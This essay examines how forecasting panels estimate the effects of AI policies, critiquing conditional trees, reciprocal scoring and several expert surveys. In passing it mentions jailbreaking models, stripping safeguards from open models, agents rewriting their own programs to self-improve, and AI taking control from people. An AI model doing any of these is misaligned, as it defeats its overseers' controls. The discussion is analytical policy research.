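There are far more possible indicators than any panel has time for. One way to choose among them is a conditional tree, a branching diagram in which each fork is an event that may or may not happen. The end of each branch gives the probability of some final outcome if events take that path.

McCaslin and colleagues built theirs from interviews of about an hour with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the human population falling below 5,000. The interviewee then thought of events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would greatly raise this probability. After choosing the best of these events, the interviewee gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had happened. The interviewer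 repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, and drew the tree during the interview. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

The interviews led to 75 questions, which the researchers ranked by value of information. A question scores highly on this measure if its answer is likely to change the forecaster's mind a lot. Let *U* be the final outcome and *c* a yes answer to the question. Then

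VOI = P(*c*) × D(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *a* is from an old one *b*:

D(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

D is zero when the answer leaves the forecast unchanged. VOI is largest for a question that would settle *U*, where it equals −P(*U*) ln P(*U*) − P(not *U*) ln P(not *U*). Dividing a question's VOI by this maximum gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about *U* that the answer is expected to remove.

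Suppose the question is "Will Congress pass the audit law?" and the chance of a yes is 30%. The chance of a harm event is now 16.2%, and it would move to 12% after a yes or 18% after a no. The two divergences are 0.0070 and 0.0012, so the VOI is 0.3 × 0.0070 + 0.7 × 0.0012, or about 0.0029. The maximum VOI is 0.443, so the answer would remove only about 0.7% of the uncertainty. The share is small, even if the law cuts the risk by a third, because a harm event remains possible but unlikely either way.

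VOI is therefore a bad guide to whether a policy is worth adopting. In McCaslin and colleagues' survey, a popular question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13% of the maximum, but a legislator can't infer from that score whether such restrictions would work. The researchers also allowed non-causal links in the trees. A question can have a high VOI without mattering to the choice if its answer would change the risk equally under every option. An organiser studying the audit law could adapt the interviews by asking the expert what event by 2029 would most change their estimate of *how much audits help*.

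To test the method, McCaslin and colleagues compared thirteen questions from their trees with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities, though only seven answered some questions. For questions resolving in 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative (*p* = .025, meaning that if the two kinds of question were equally informative, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in forty). For questions resolving later, the tree questions were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

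The "nine times" figure depends heavily on one superforecaster's answer. Among the questions resolving in 2030, the one about AI taking control away from people had the highest average, at 3.55% of the maximum. One superforecaster gave this event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. On those figures, half of this person's total extinction risk comes from cases where the event happens, and the formula gives 25% of the maximum. The other seven superforecasters must have averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. Leaving out this one answer would lower the average for the 2030 tree questions by about a third and bring the ratio closer to six than to nine.

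The comparison was also uneven. The researchers chose most of the thirteen tree questions after a quick screening for informativeness, in which the same superforecasters took part, but chose the Metaculus questions for popularity. People who post questions on Metaculus are usually not trying to find out what would change someone's mind about extinction. The result is good evidence that these eight people found the screened questions more informative than the popular ones. It doesn't show how large the advantage would be for another panel or topic, or whether forecasters would change their minds as they predicted.

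Another panel might well choose different questions. For the worried experts, the most informative question was whether anyone would have built a safe, human-level AI by 2070. It scored 14.7% of the maximum for them, but only 0.4% for the superforecasters. Both groups were tiny, but an organiser who lets only one side choose the questions could easily miss what matters to the other.

The process took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers. McCaslin and colleagues now suggest holding shorter interviews and writing up only one or two questions from each.

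### Asking for the numbers

Along with the two forecasts in a paired question, the organiser should ask for the chance that the law passes and the overall chance of harm, because the four numbers have to fit together:

P(harm) = P(law) × P(harm | law) + P(no law) × P(harm | no law).

If a forecaster gives the law a 30% chance of passing, and puts the risk at 12% with the law and 18% without it, the overall risk should be 16.2%. A forecaster who instead gives an overall risk of 10% has made a mistake, since any weighted average of 12% and 18% lies between them. The organiser should point out the conflict and let the forecaster decide which number to change.

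McCaslin and colleagues ran a looser check. Their survey software prompted forecasters to revise if their overall probability of extinction was lower than their probability that the event and extinction would both happen. The 10% forecaster would pass this check, because the probability of both the law and extinction is only 3.6%. The software would then calculate a 9.1% risk without the law, although the forecaster would have said 18% if asked. Even on this looser check, many of the superforecasters and experts gave inconsistent answers at first.

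A joint table prevents the problem. The forecaster divides 100% among the four combinations of law and harm, and the organiser calculates the conditional forecasts by division, as with the prices of Hanson's four assets in the opening section. However, this format requires people to estimate very small numbers. If the law has a 5% chance of passing and the risk of harm if it passes is 12%, the entry for "law and harm" is 0.6%. A forecaster who rounds this to 1% unintentionally raises the forecast risk under the law to 20%, which makes the law look harmful.

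Tables also grow quickly. McCaslin and colleagues had seven superforecasters fill in one for four yes-or-no questions, which meant estimating a probability and a risk of extinction for each of sixteen scenarios. The spreadsheet showed the overall risk that their entries implied. Two of the seven ended up with overall estimates about four times as high as those they had given months before. The researchers could not say whether the exercise or the news had changed the forecasters' minds.

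Paired questions and joint tables both produce conditional forecasts, so both have the confounding described in the previous section. To ask for the policy effect itself, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) suggest a more down-to-earth supposition than a coin toss in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Forecasters imagine that the government puts the policy into force immediately and that everything else is as it is now. Because no later event can influence adoption, they don't have to consider the political circumstances in which the policy would pass. If the question supposed adoption a year from now, they would have to consider all the states the world might be in by then.

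Karger and colleagues compare this answer with an ordinary forecast, which understates the policy's effect because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the ordinary forecast already includes some chance that the government will adopt the policy. In the previous section's example with the AI incidents, the ordinary forecast is about 3.06% and the risk with the law imposed is 2.16%, a gap of 0.9 points. The true effect is 1.44 points, because the risk would be 3.6% if Congress could not pass the law at all. A further question can ask the panel for that last figure.

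The averaging check does not apply to these answers. In that example the law had a 20% chance of passing, and

0.2 × 2.16% + 0.8 × 3.6% ≈ 3.31%,

which is more than the correct overall risk of 3.06%. The forecaster hasn't made a mistake. The answers don't average to the overall risk because Congress is likelier to act in dangerous times, when the law does the most good. An organiser who made the forecaster "correct" them would be putting the confounding back in.

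It seems best to ask for both conditional forecasts and forecasts about imposed policies, and to label each clearly. One of the two conditional forecasts will eventually be scored, which gives some evidence of skill, but the legislator needs the forecasts about imposed policies. If a forecaster gives 4.08% for harm when Congress passes the law and 2.16% for harm when someone imposes it, the difference shows how much bad news they would infer from a yes vote. Forecasters can then explain what they think that news would be.

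### Combining the answers

Organisers usually report a panel's median, since one wild answer can't move it far. With policy effects, they have to decide whether to subtract before or after taking the median. Suppose three forecasters give these invented estimates of the risk:

| | Without the law | With the law | Change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 10% | 11% | +1 |
| Tom | 20% | 21% | +1 |
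| Ruth | 30% | 5% | −25 |
| Median | 20% | 11% | +1 |

Two of the three forecasters think the law slightly raises the risk, and the median of the three individual changes is +1 point. But the median forecast with the law is nine points lower than the median without it, because the first is Ines's forecast and the second is Tom's. Nobody on the panel expects an effect of that size.

With averages, the order makes no difference. The average change is about −7.7 points either way, but nearly all of it comes from Ruth. Ratios are even more sensitive to a single opinion. McCaslin and colleagues report that their superforecasters would on average multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 13.4 if AI took control away from people. One of the eight multiplied it by 100, and the other seven on average left it unchanged.

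The organiser should therefore keep each person's answers together, calculate the effect they imply, and publish the spread of these effects as well as the median. In this case, it is more useful to tell a legislator that two people expect a small harm and one expects a large benefit than to give any single number. The spread also gives the organiser a reason to ask Ruth what her forecast is based on.

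### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Panellists have less reason to put in the work a good forecast takes when their answers will never be checked against a result. This applies to questions about harms in the distant future, questions about policies that governments don't adopt, and all questions about imposed policies. Reciprocal scoring is one way to reward effort on such questions.

1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate.
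2. Both teams receive the same questions, such as the risk of harm with the audit law and without it.
3. Team members share research and arguments, and each enters a forecast.
4. The organiser takes the median forecast of each team.
5. Each forecaster earns more the closer he or she comes to the *other* team's median, usually measured, as in a Brier score, by the squared difference.

The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in, but the method relies on people expecting each other to be serious, so the organiser needs people with a reputation for effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on. They could also settle on a different answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill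 in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all agree. They could all answer zero without doing any work, and none would gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the research, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, the other two must do it as well to have a chance of winning.

The same researchers also give a mathematical version. A forecaster reports *f*, cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. The best report is then

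*f* = (α × own estimate + π × expected estimate of the others) / (α + π).

In the model, everyone receives an independent and unbiased piece of evidence. A forecaster's best guess about the others' forecasts is then the same as their best guess about the truth, so forecasters do best by answering honestly.

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it also rewards shared error. If the teams all rely on the same faulty study, they will agree and win prizes for wrong forecasts. A forecaster who has spotted the fault has a reason to hide it. Suppose she believes that the risk is 12%, expects the other team to say 18%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best report is (12 + 3 × 18)/4 = 16.5%. A larger prize should encourage everyone to work harder, but it would also push her report closer to 18%.

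Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have been well calibrated on many subjects, so nobody should assume that the other team is biased. They recommend large teams in case a forecaster has unusual information. If a forecaster has read an obscure article, and each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But large teams do not help when the forecaster is an employee who knows about an unreported incident at an AI company, because the other team cannot find out about it by searching.

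The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers could be checked. After exclusions, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly told some that prizes would go to the forecasters closest to the actual results, and others that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew its prizes would be awarded by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people rewarded for matching the results, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the superforecasters, and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the two rewarded groups could easily be due to chance.

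On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, the reciprocal group did somewhat worse than the group scored on results (−0.51 against −0.61, *p* = .03) but still beat the control group. So the incentive seems to work about as well as ordinary scoring when people can look up most of the relevant facts and know their target is a skilled panel. None of the ten questions was about the effect of a policy.

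The researchers' other study was about policy effects. In August 2020 they recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records and asked them to forecast total US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, first as things stood and then with each of thirteen policies or bundles of policies in force. Participants worked alone for four days, then had ten more to discuss and revise their forecasts within their teams. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The forecasters expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to help most, preventing more than 40,000 deaths that year, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to help least.

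These effects are differences between medians, so the problem with Ines, Tom and Ruth could arise here too. They also include only what a federal policy would add to what states and cities were already doing. A federal ban on large gatherings might seem weak only because many places already had one, just as a federal audit law might seem weak given the Illinois one.

The agreement between the teams is hard to interpret. They had no contact, but they could read the same models and newspapers, and the organisers were paying them to agree. They also made the same large mistake of forecasting too few deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the US reported almost 379,000. The median for the whole of 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had passed 300,000 deaths for that year by the end of September. A ranking of policies can still be correct despite an error like that,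 as the opening section noted about prices, but the estimated number of lives saved probably can't.

Later research partly supports the ranking. Karger and colleagues cite studies that also found bans on larger gatherings and contact tracing to be among the weaker measures. However, the forecasters had rated the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found little evidence that such orders worked better than the alternatives. The researchers suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. That may be true, but vague conditions make it easy to explain away a mismatch like this.

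Of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed. They put the average difference at 15%. That isn't alarming for a panel on COVID-19, where the forecasters had similar information and no strong loyalties. But experts and superforecasters disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a forecaster on that subject has more reason to suspect that the other team will be wrong and to report something other than their own belief.

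People may also confuse being asked for their own view with being asked to predict everyone else's. This problem arose when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its AI panel what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that many respondents probably estimated how likely each scenario was instead, because the question was long and complicated and included no reminder of what to estimate. The Institute changed its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. titotal recommends asking separately for a direct probability and for a forecast that can be scored.

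An organiser using reciprocal scoring for the audit law should do the same, asking each panellist first for a private estimate, with no prize attached, and then for a prediction of the other team's median. If most of the panel privately believes 12% but predicts that the others will say 18%, the organiser has found a shared error that would have been missed if each panellist had given only one number.

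## What forecasts say about particular AI policies

Panels have forecast the effects of several AI policies, some of which could replace or supplement the audit law. The policies range in precision from a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy users of electricity to unspecified "pragmatic" efforts, and legislators can learn more from forecasts about the more precise ones.

### Safeguards against a man-made epidemic

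The most encouraging forecast is in the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study of biological risk. Its 46 experts gave a median 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.25% when they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards.

If subtracting the medians is valid here (the previous section showed that it isn't always), the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI added.

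But a legislator has to adopt several measures to get that benefit. The Institute summarises the package as measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The scenario also required frontier models to be proprietary, so that nobody outside the company could download one and remove its safeguards. Banning open frontier models is far more controversial than screening DNA orders. The scenario also required "major economies" to mandate the screening, which no single legislature can arrange.

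The 0.4% is the risk with all of this in force. It is compatible with very different views about the parts, as these invented figures show:

| | Screening only | Model safeguards only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening does nearly all the work | 0.45% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Either measure nearly suffices | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.4% |
| Neither does much without the other | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

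In the top row, Congress could pass a screening law and leave open models alone. The middle row would make sense if an amateur needs both instructions and DNA, so that blocking either one stops the attempt. Whichever measure Congress passed first would lower the risk by 0.7 points, and the second would lower it by only another 0.15. In the bottom row, passing only one of the measures would achieve very little. An organiser advising on separate bills needs forecasts for each measure alone as well as for both and neither.

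It's also slightly unclear what the experts held fixed. If AI *has* enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, a safeguard that stops models from helping them seems to contradict the assumption. Presumably most of the experts imagined models that were capable of helping anyone but would refuse to. An expert who took the wording literally would have expected model safeguards to help little.

### Restrictions on self-improving agents

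An earlier exercise also combined policies, though less obviously. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred 2023) describes a two-day workshop run by the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the group behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. About 20 professional forecasters and experts on AI or AI policy took part, but on average only five or six answered each question.

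One worry at the time was that agents such as Auto-GPT, which use a program wrapped around a language model to let it plan and act, might repeatedly improve themselves by rewriting that program. A possible remedy was to stop models from sending requests to themselves through their API, the interface that outside software uses to access a model. The median forecast probability of such self-improvement was 90% without API restrictions and 67% with them.

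The participants also considered export controls that would ban anyone in the US from releasing an open model above a certain level of power. They estimated a 60% chance of self-improvement with both policies in place, and 90% with only one or neither.

Aldred concluded that anyone worried about self-improving agents should see API restrictions as potentially a high-impact policy. But the participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027, and the two policies together a 5% chance. In five sevenths of the futures with API restrictions, then, export controls are in force too. If *x* is the chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone,

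5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × *x* = 67%,

which gives *x* = 84.5%. On these figures, API restrictions alone would lower the chance of self-improvement by 5.5 points, and most of the apparent 23-point benefit depends on having export controls as well.

The 84.5% is sensitive to small changes in its inputs, which are all medians from a handful of people. If the chance of both policies were 4%, *x* would be about 76%, and if it were 6%, *x* would be more than 100%, which is impossible. Still, someone who read only the question about API restrictions would not know that the answer was largely about two policies.

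The outcome is also vague. Aldred doesn't say by what date the self-improvement would happen or how much improvement counts. An agent that edits its own instructions and gets slightly better at booking flights has arguably improved itself, but hardly anyone would want a law against that.

Answers from such small groups can also be hard to reconcile. Participants gave a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, rising to 68% with limits on computing power, because the leading companies could no longer race ahead. But their median estimate of the number of developers at the forefront of transformative AI was four, with an upper quartile of seven. The answers don't strictly conflict, because the second question was about the moment such AI arrives, whenever that is, but they would give a legislator quite different pictures of the industry.

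### A package that nobody defined

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the other experts' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds, run between September and November 2025. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, but experts estimated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

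For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once for each of two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations would continue their existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. In the other scenario, they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The highest level of harm, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

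The average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and for five with pragmatic efforts. It stayed above 5% for all of them. These are some of the larger changes:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
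| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues didn't tell the experts what the efforts would be. They kept the description short because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored the answers. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One may have been thinking of an audit law, another of licences and a third of voluntary promises by the companies, so the average of their answers doesn't estimate the effect of any particular law Congress could pass.

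The table also doesn't show which risk would respond best to policy. The risk from competition fell by more than half and the risk from centralised power by about two fifths. Saeri and colleagues point out that a bigger fall could mean that experts consider a risk easier to reduce, that work on it has already begun, or only that it started higher. Each risk also had a different group of raters.

The forecasts are of limited use even for deciding whether to act. They are conditional on the efforts being cost-effective, and a cost-effective measure is worth taking by definition. The experts therefore had no way to say that governments should do nothing about AI.

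The forecasts provide some evidence on whether modest measures would be enough. Even when experts could imagine any sensible and affordable programme, they gave weapons and cyberattacks a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Anyone who accepts that figure has a reason to consider more expensive measures, such as licensing or a halt to some kinds of development.

The figure may well be too high. By the arithmetic in the opening section, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the chance of a major AI harm event by the end of 2031 at about 16%. That requires only 50 deaths, or the same $100 billion in damage. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability for dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths was much higher and there was a year less to reach it. Some of the difference must come from the intangible harms, and some from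 reporting averages instead of medians. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their panellists specialise in AI risk but have no particular record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than others in their field.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts on how effective they thought individual mitigations would be. Answers like these could help Congress draw up a shortlist. But to weigh a measure against its cost, Congress would also need the probability of harm with and without it, which these answers don't give.

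### When the benefit depends on what AI can do

The forecast benefit of the biological safeguards, 0.85 points, applies only to futures in which AI can help half of all amateurs make influenza. If, for illustration, there is a 5% chance of that by 2028, those futures add only about 0.04 points to the benefit expected today. A legislator therefore also needs to know how likely AI is to reach that capability, which forecasters have found hard to judge.

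In the same study, the median expert said the annual risk of an epidemic would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The Institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test OpenAI's o3 model, and found that it had done so by April 2025.

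If the experts had meant their conditional forecast literally, the news should have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. A later survey suggests that it did not. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists that they put together after August 2025. The panel's median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though models had passed the virology test months before and the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

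The two panels had different mixes of people, and some of the later respondents may not have heard about the test. A good test score may also have seemed less alarming once it had happened. A conditional forecast records what people *expect* to believe if something happens, and they may be wrong about that.

The later panel also forecast the results of an experiment. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had language models. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with models to complete all three tasks. In fact 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

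Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked how future experiments would change the forecasts. If half the novices with models completed the tasks, the median forecast would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier study. But the panel expected only 7% to succeed if Active Site repeated the experiment in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the panel is right, the situation in which safeguards would do the most good is still some way off. That's not very reassuring, because forecasters had underestimated models on the written test and overestimated them in the laboratory, so a legislator can't correct for their errors by adjusting the forecasts in one direction.

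### Economic policies under ordinary and rapid progress

One survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked directly how the effect of a policy depends on the speed of AI progress. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

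Participants forecast how each of six policies would change US economic growth and labour force participation (the share of adults who are working or looking for work) in 2030, compared with having none of the six. They based these forecasts first on their general expectations about AI, and then on an assumption of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the economists' median estimates, given as a range where the two sets of forecasts differ.

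| Policy | Annual growth, in points | Participation, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers, for up to two years, paid for by a small payroll tax | +0.1 to +0.2 | +0.5 to +1 |
| Unemployment insurance: 75% of salary for up to 18 months after automation, paid for by employers | 0 | 0 |
| Basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult, paid for by a 15% value-added tax | 0 | −2 |
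| "Manhattan Project for AI": 0.4% of GDP a year on research and infrastructure, paid for by a 0.7% value-added tax | +0.2 to +0.3 | 0 |
| Compute tax: $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy AI users, paid out to consumers | 0 | 0 |
| Job guarantee: at least $15 an hour with benefits, paid for by a 0.5% value-added tax | 0 | +1 to +2 |

These conditions are much better than "pragmatic efforts" because each description includes the amount and the source of the money. The forecast for a basic income is therefore also a forecast for a large new tax, and economists who opposed the policy cited both the tax and the weaker incentive to work. The two assumptions about AI are also useful, because retraining is forecast to do twice as much for growth and for participation if progress is rapid. Several economists nevertheless doubted that any such programme could keep up with AI.

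The policies' forecast effects on growth are no larger than the noise in the survey. In the main part of the survey, the economists' median growth forecast under rapid progress was 3.3%. In the policy part, it was 3% under rapid progress with none of the six policies. The economists thought most of the policies unlikely in the near term, so assuming that none would exist shouldn't have lowered the forecast by 0.3 percentage points. Rounding may explain the gap, but the gap is as big as the largest effect in the growth column.

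Actual growth figures couldn't confirm effects of this size either. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' uncertainty and disagreement and calculated a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for growth in 2030. If the US adopted the retraining plan and growth was 2.6% instead of 2.5%, nobody could tell whether the plan had caused the difference.

The economists' support for a policy also did not depend only on its forecast effects. Only 13.7% supported the job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public, although it had the largest forecast benefit for participation. But 62.3% supported the unemployment insurance, although their median forecast was no benefit for either outcome. Some valued it as a way to keep society stable, which neither outcome measures.

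For someone worried about AI risk, the more serious omission is harm. The Manhattan Project for AI has the best growth forecast, but it is meant to speed up AI progress, and experts on the Institute's 2026 panel think a global catastrophe is more likely if that progress is rapid. A legislator who saw only the growth column would see the project's benefits but not its main danger.

### Slower AI and policies that slow AI

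In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A policy that slowed AI would not necessarily reduce the risk by eight percentage points, because these forecasts are conditional on the speed of progress and not on a policy.

But the forecasters were imagining a world in which progress is slow for whatever reason. In most such worlds, progress is probably slow because the current methods stop working so well and nobody finds better ones, which makes AI less dangerous for decades. If a government holds progress back instead, the powerful methods still exist, and companies can go on using them abroad, in secret or after the law expires.

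Suppose (the figures are invented) that progress is slow for technical reasons in nine out of ten slow futures, with a 1.5% risk of catastrophe, and because of government policy in the tenth, with a 6.5% risk. The average is

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 6.5% = 2%,

which matches the experts' median. Yet a policy that turned a rapid future into a slow one would only reduce the risk from 10% to 6.5%.

A policy also would not always succeed, and in many futures rapid progress would not happen even without it. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance on average. A policy that halved that chance would prevent rapid progress in seven futures out of a hundred. Even with the full gap of eight points, this would reduce risk by 0.56 points. With the invented gap of 3.5 points, the reduction would be about a quarter of a point.

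How a government slows AI down also matters, because a treaty, a tax and a ban could all lead to "slow progress" but have different side effects. Participants at the 2023 workshop thought limits on computing power would leave more developers at the forefront, which could intensify the race between them, although those who discussed this thought the slowdown would probably matter more.

The scenarios also don't specify how long a policy would last. They describe AI capabilities only up to 2030, but nearly all the forecast risk comes later. The median expert puts the risk by 2030 at only 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. A forecaster could assume that slow progress continues until 2100 or that it ends in 2031, whereas a law can expire or be repealed after an election.

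The gap is still meaningful. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. A policy that gave them more time would help with that, whatever the technical situation. The survey is therefore decent evidence that these experts consider speed itself a danger, but it provides little evidence of how much any policy would improve safety.

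An organiser could ask about the policy itself: "Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the US imposes a five-year cap on the computing power that developers may use to train a model, and everything else is as it is now. How likely is rapid progress by 2030, and how likely is a catastrophe by 2100?" The organiser could then ask the same questions without the cap and compare the answers. The panel should also forecast what the public would lose if AI's benefits came later, which the Institute left to its next survey.

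### Whether governments will act

Most of these panels doubted that governments would adopt the policies soon. The economists' median chances of adoption by the end of 2026 ranged from less than 1% for the basic income and the job guarantee to 15% for the Manhattan Project for AI. Participants in the 2023 workshop gave a 15% chance of limits on computing capacity by 2027, a 7% chance that software tracking how chips are used would be compulsory by 2028, and a 16% chance of a treaty between the US and China by 2030 on transparency about large training runs.

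Participants in the workshop put the chance of US limits on training compute by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first and 10% if it didn't. A past catastrophe is therefore a confounder for any question about what such limits achieve. The definition of a moderate catastrophe was loose, requiring only a disaster that led a head of state, cabinet member or similar official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 80%.

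The deadlines for some of the workshop's forecasts have now passed. The US did not limit training compute before 2025, so whichever conditional forecast applies has a good Brier score: 0.01 if there was no moderate catastrophe and 0.09 if there was. The participants gave a 40% chance that both major candidates would discuss AI meaningfully in the 2024 presidential debates, where it came up only in passing. They also gave a 45% chance that an open-source model would equal GPT-4 by 2027. This had happened by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under a permissive licence.

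Workshop participants gave a 15% chance that the US would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. In October 2023, about five months after Aldred published the results, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require such reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The predicted event happened if any requirement before the deadline counts, but not if the requirement had to be in force at the deadline. This difference would matter even more for a forecast about the *effect* of reporting, because a rule that lasts fifteen months can't do much about harm in 2031.

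By 2026, forecasters were less doubtful about government action. The median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that a major government would restrict an AI system's initial release by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute decided that the directive didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. The directive also wouldn't have met the 2023 workshop's definition of export controls, which concerned the release of open models.

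## How accurate forecasts under stated conditions have been

It is hard to measure how often forecasters correctly estimate the difference a policy would make. If they forecast 12% with the audit law and 18% without it, only the forecast for whichever condition occurs can be scored, and a good score on that forecast is weak evidence that the estimated difference is right.

### Why a good score isn't enough

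Suppose three forecasters give these invented answers about the risk of a major AI harm event:

| | With the law | Without the law | Implied effect of the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 12% | 18% | six points less risk |
| Ben | 12% | 12% | none |
| Chloe | 12% | 6% | six points more risk |

If Congress passes the law, all three get the same Brier score, which is 0.0144 if no harm event follows and 0.7744 if one does. If Congress doesn't pass it, their scores will differ, but nobody will learn whether 12% was a good forecast for the world with the law.

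It can take thousands of questions to show that one forecaster is more accurate than another. In a hypothetical series of policies like this one, none has any effect, so the risk is always 18%. Ada says 12% for each policy if a government adopts it, and a fourth forecaster, Dan, correctly says 18%. On the policies that governments do adopt, Ada's score is worse than Dan's by an average of 0.06², or 0.0036. But the gap between their scores varies by chance from one policy to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.046. Governments would have to adopt about 650 of these policies for Dan's expected lead to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out luck. If they adopt one in ten, the organiser needs about 6,500 paired questions.

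Even if every conditional forecast were correct, a confounder could make the difference between two of them a misleading estimate of a response's effect, as in the earlier example with AI incidents. More direct tests of whether forecasts capture that effect need a setting where both branches can be observed, such as a simulation or a randomised experiment.

### Conditional questions that have resolved

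The forecasting site Metaculus hosts paired questions called conditional pairs. It scores only forecasts on the question whose condition is met, as it explains in *Introducing Conditional Pairs*.

From October 2023 to the end of 2024, Metaculus ran a tournament made up entirely of conditional pairs. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) announced plans for about 60 pairs and lists 50. Metaculus does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for the tournament or for conditional pairs in general. Even if it had, fifty questions would be far too few to distinguish Ada from Dan.

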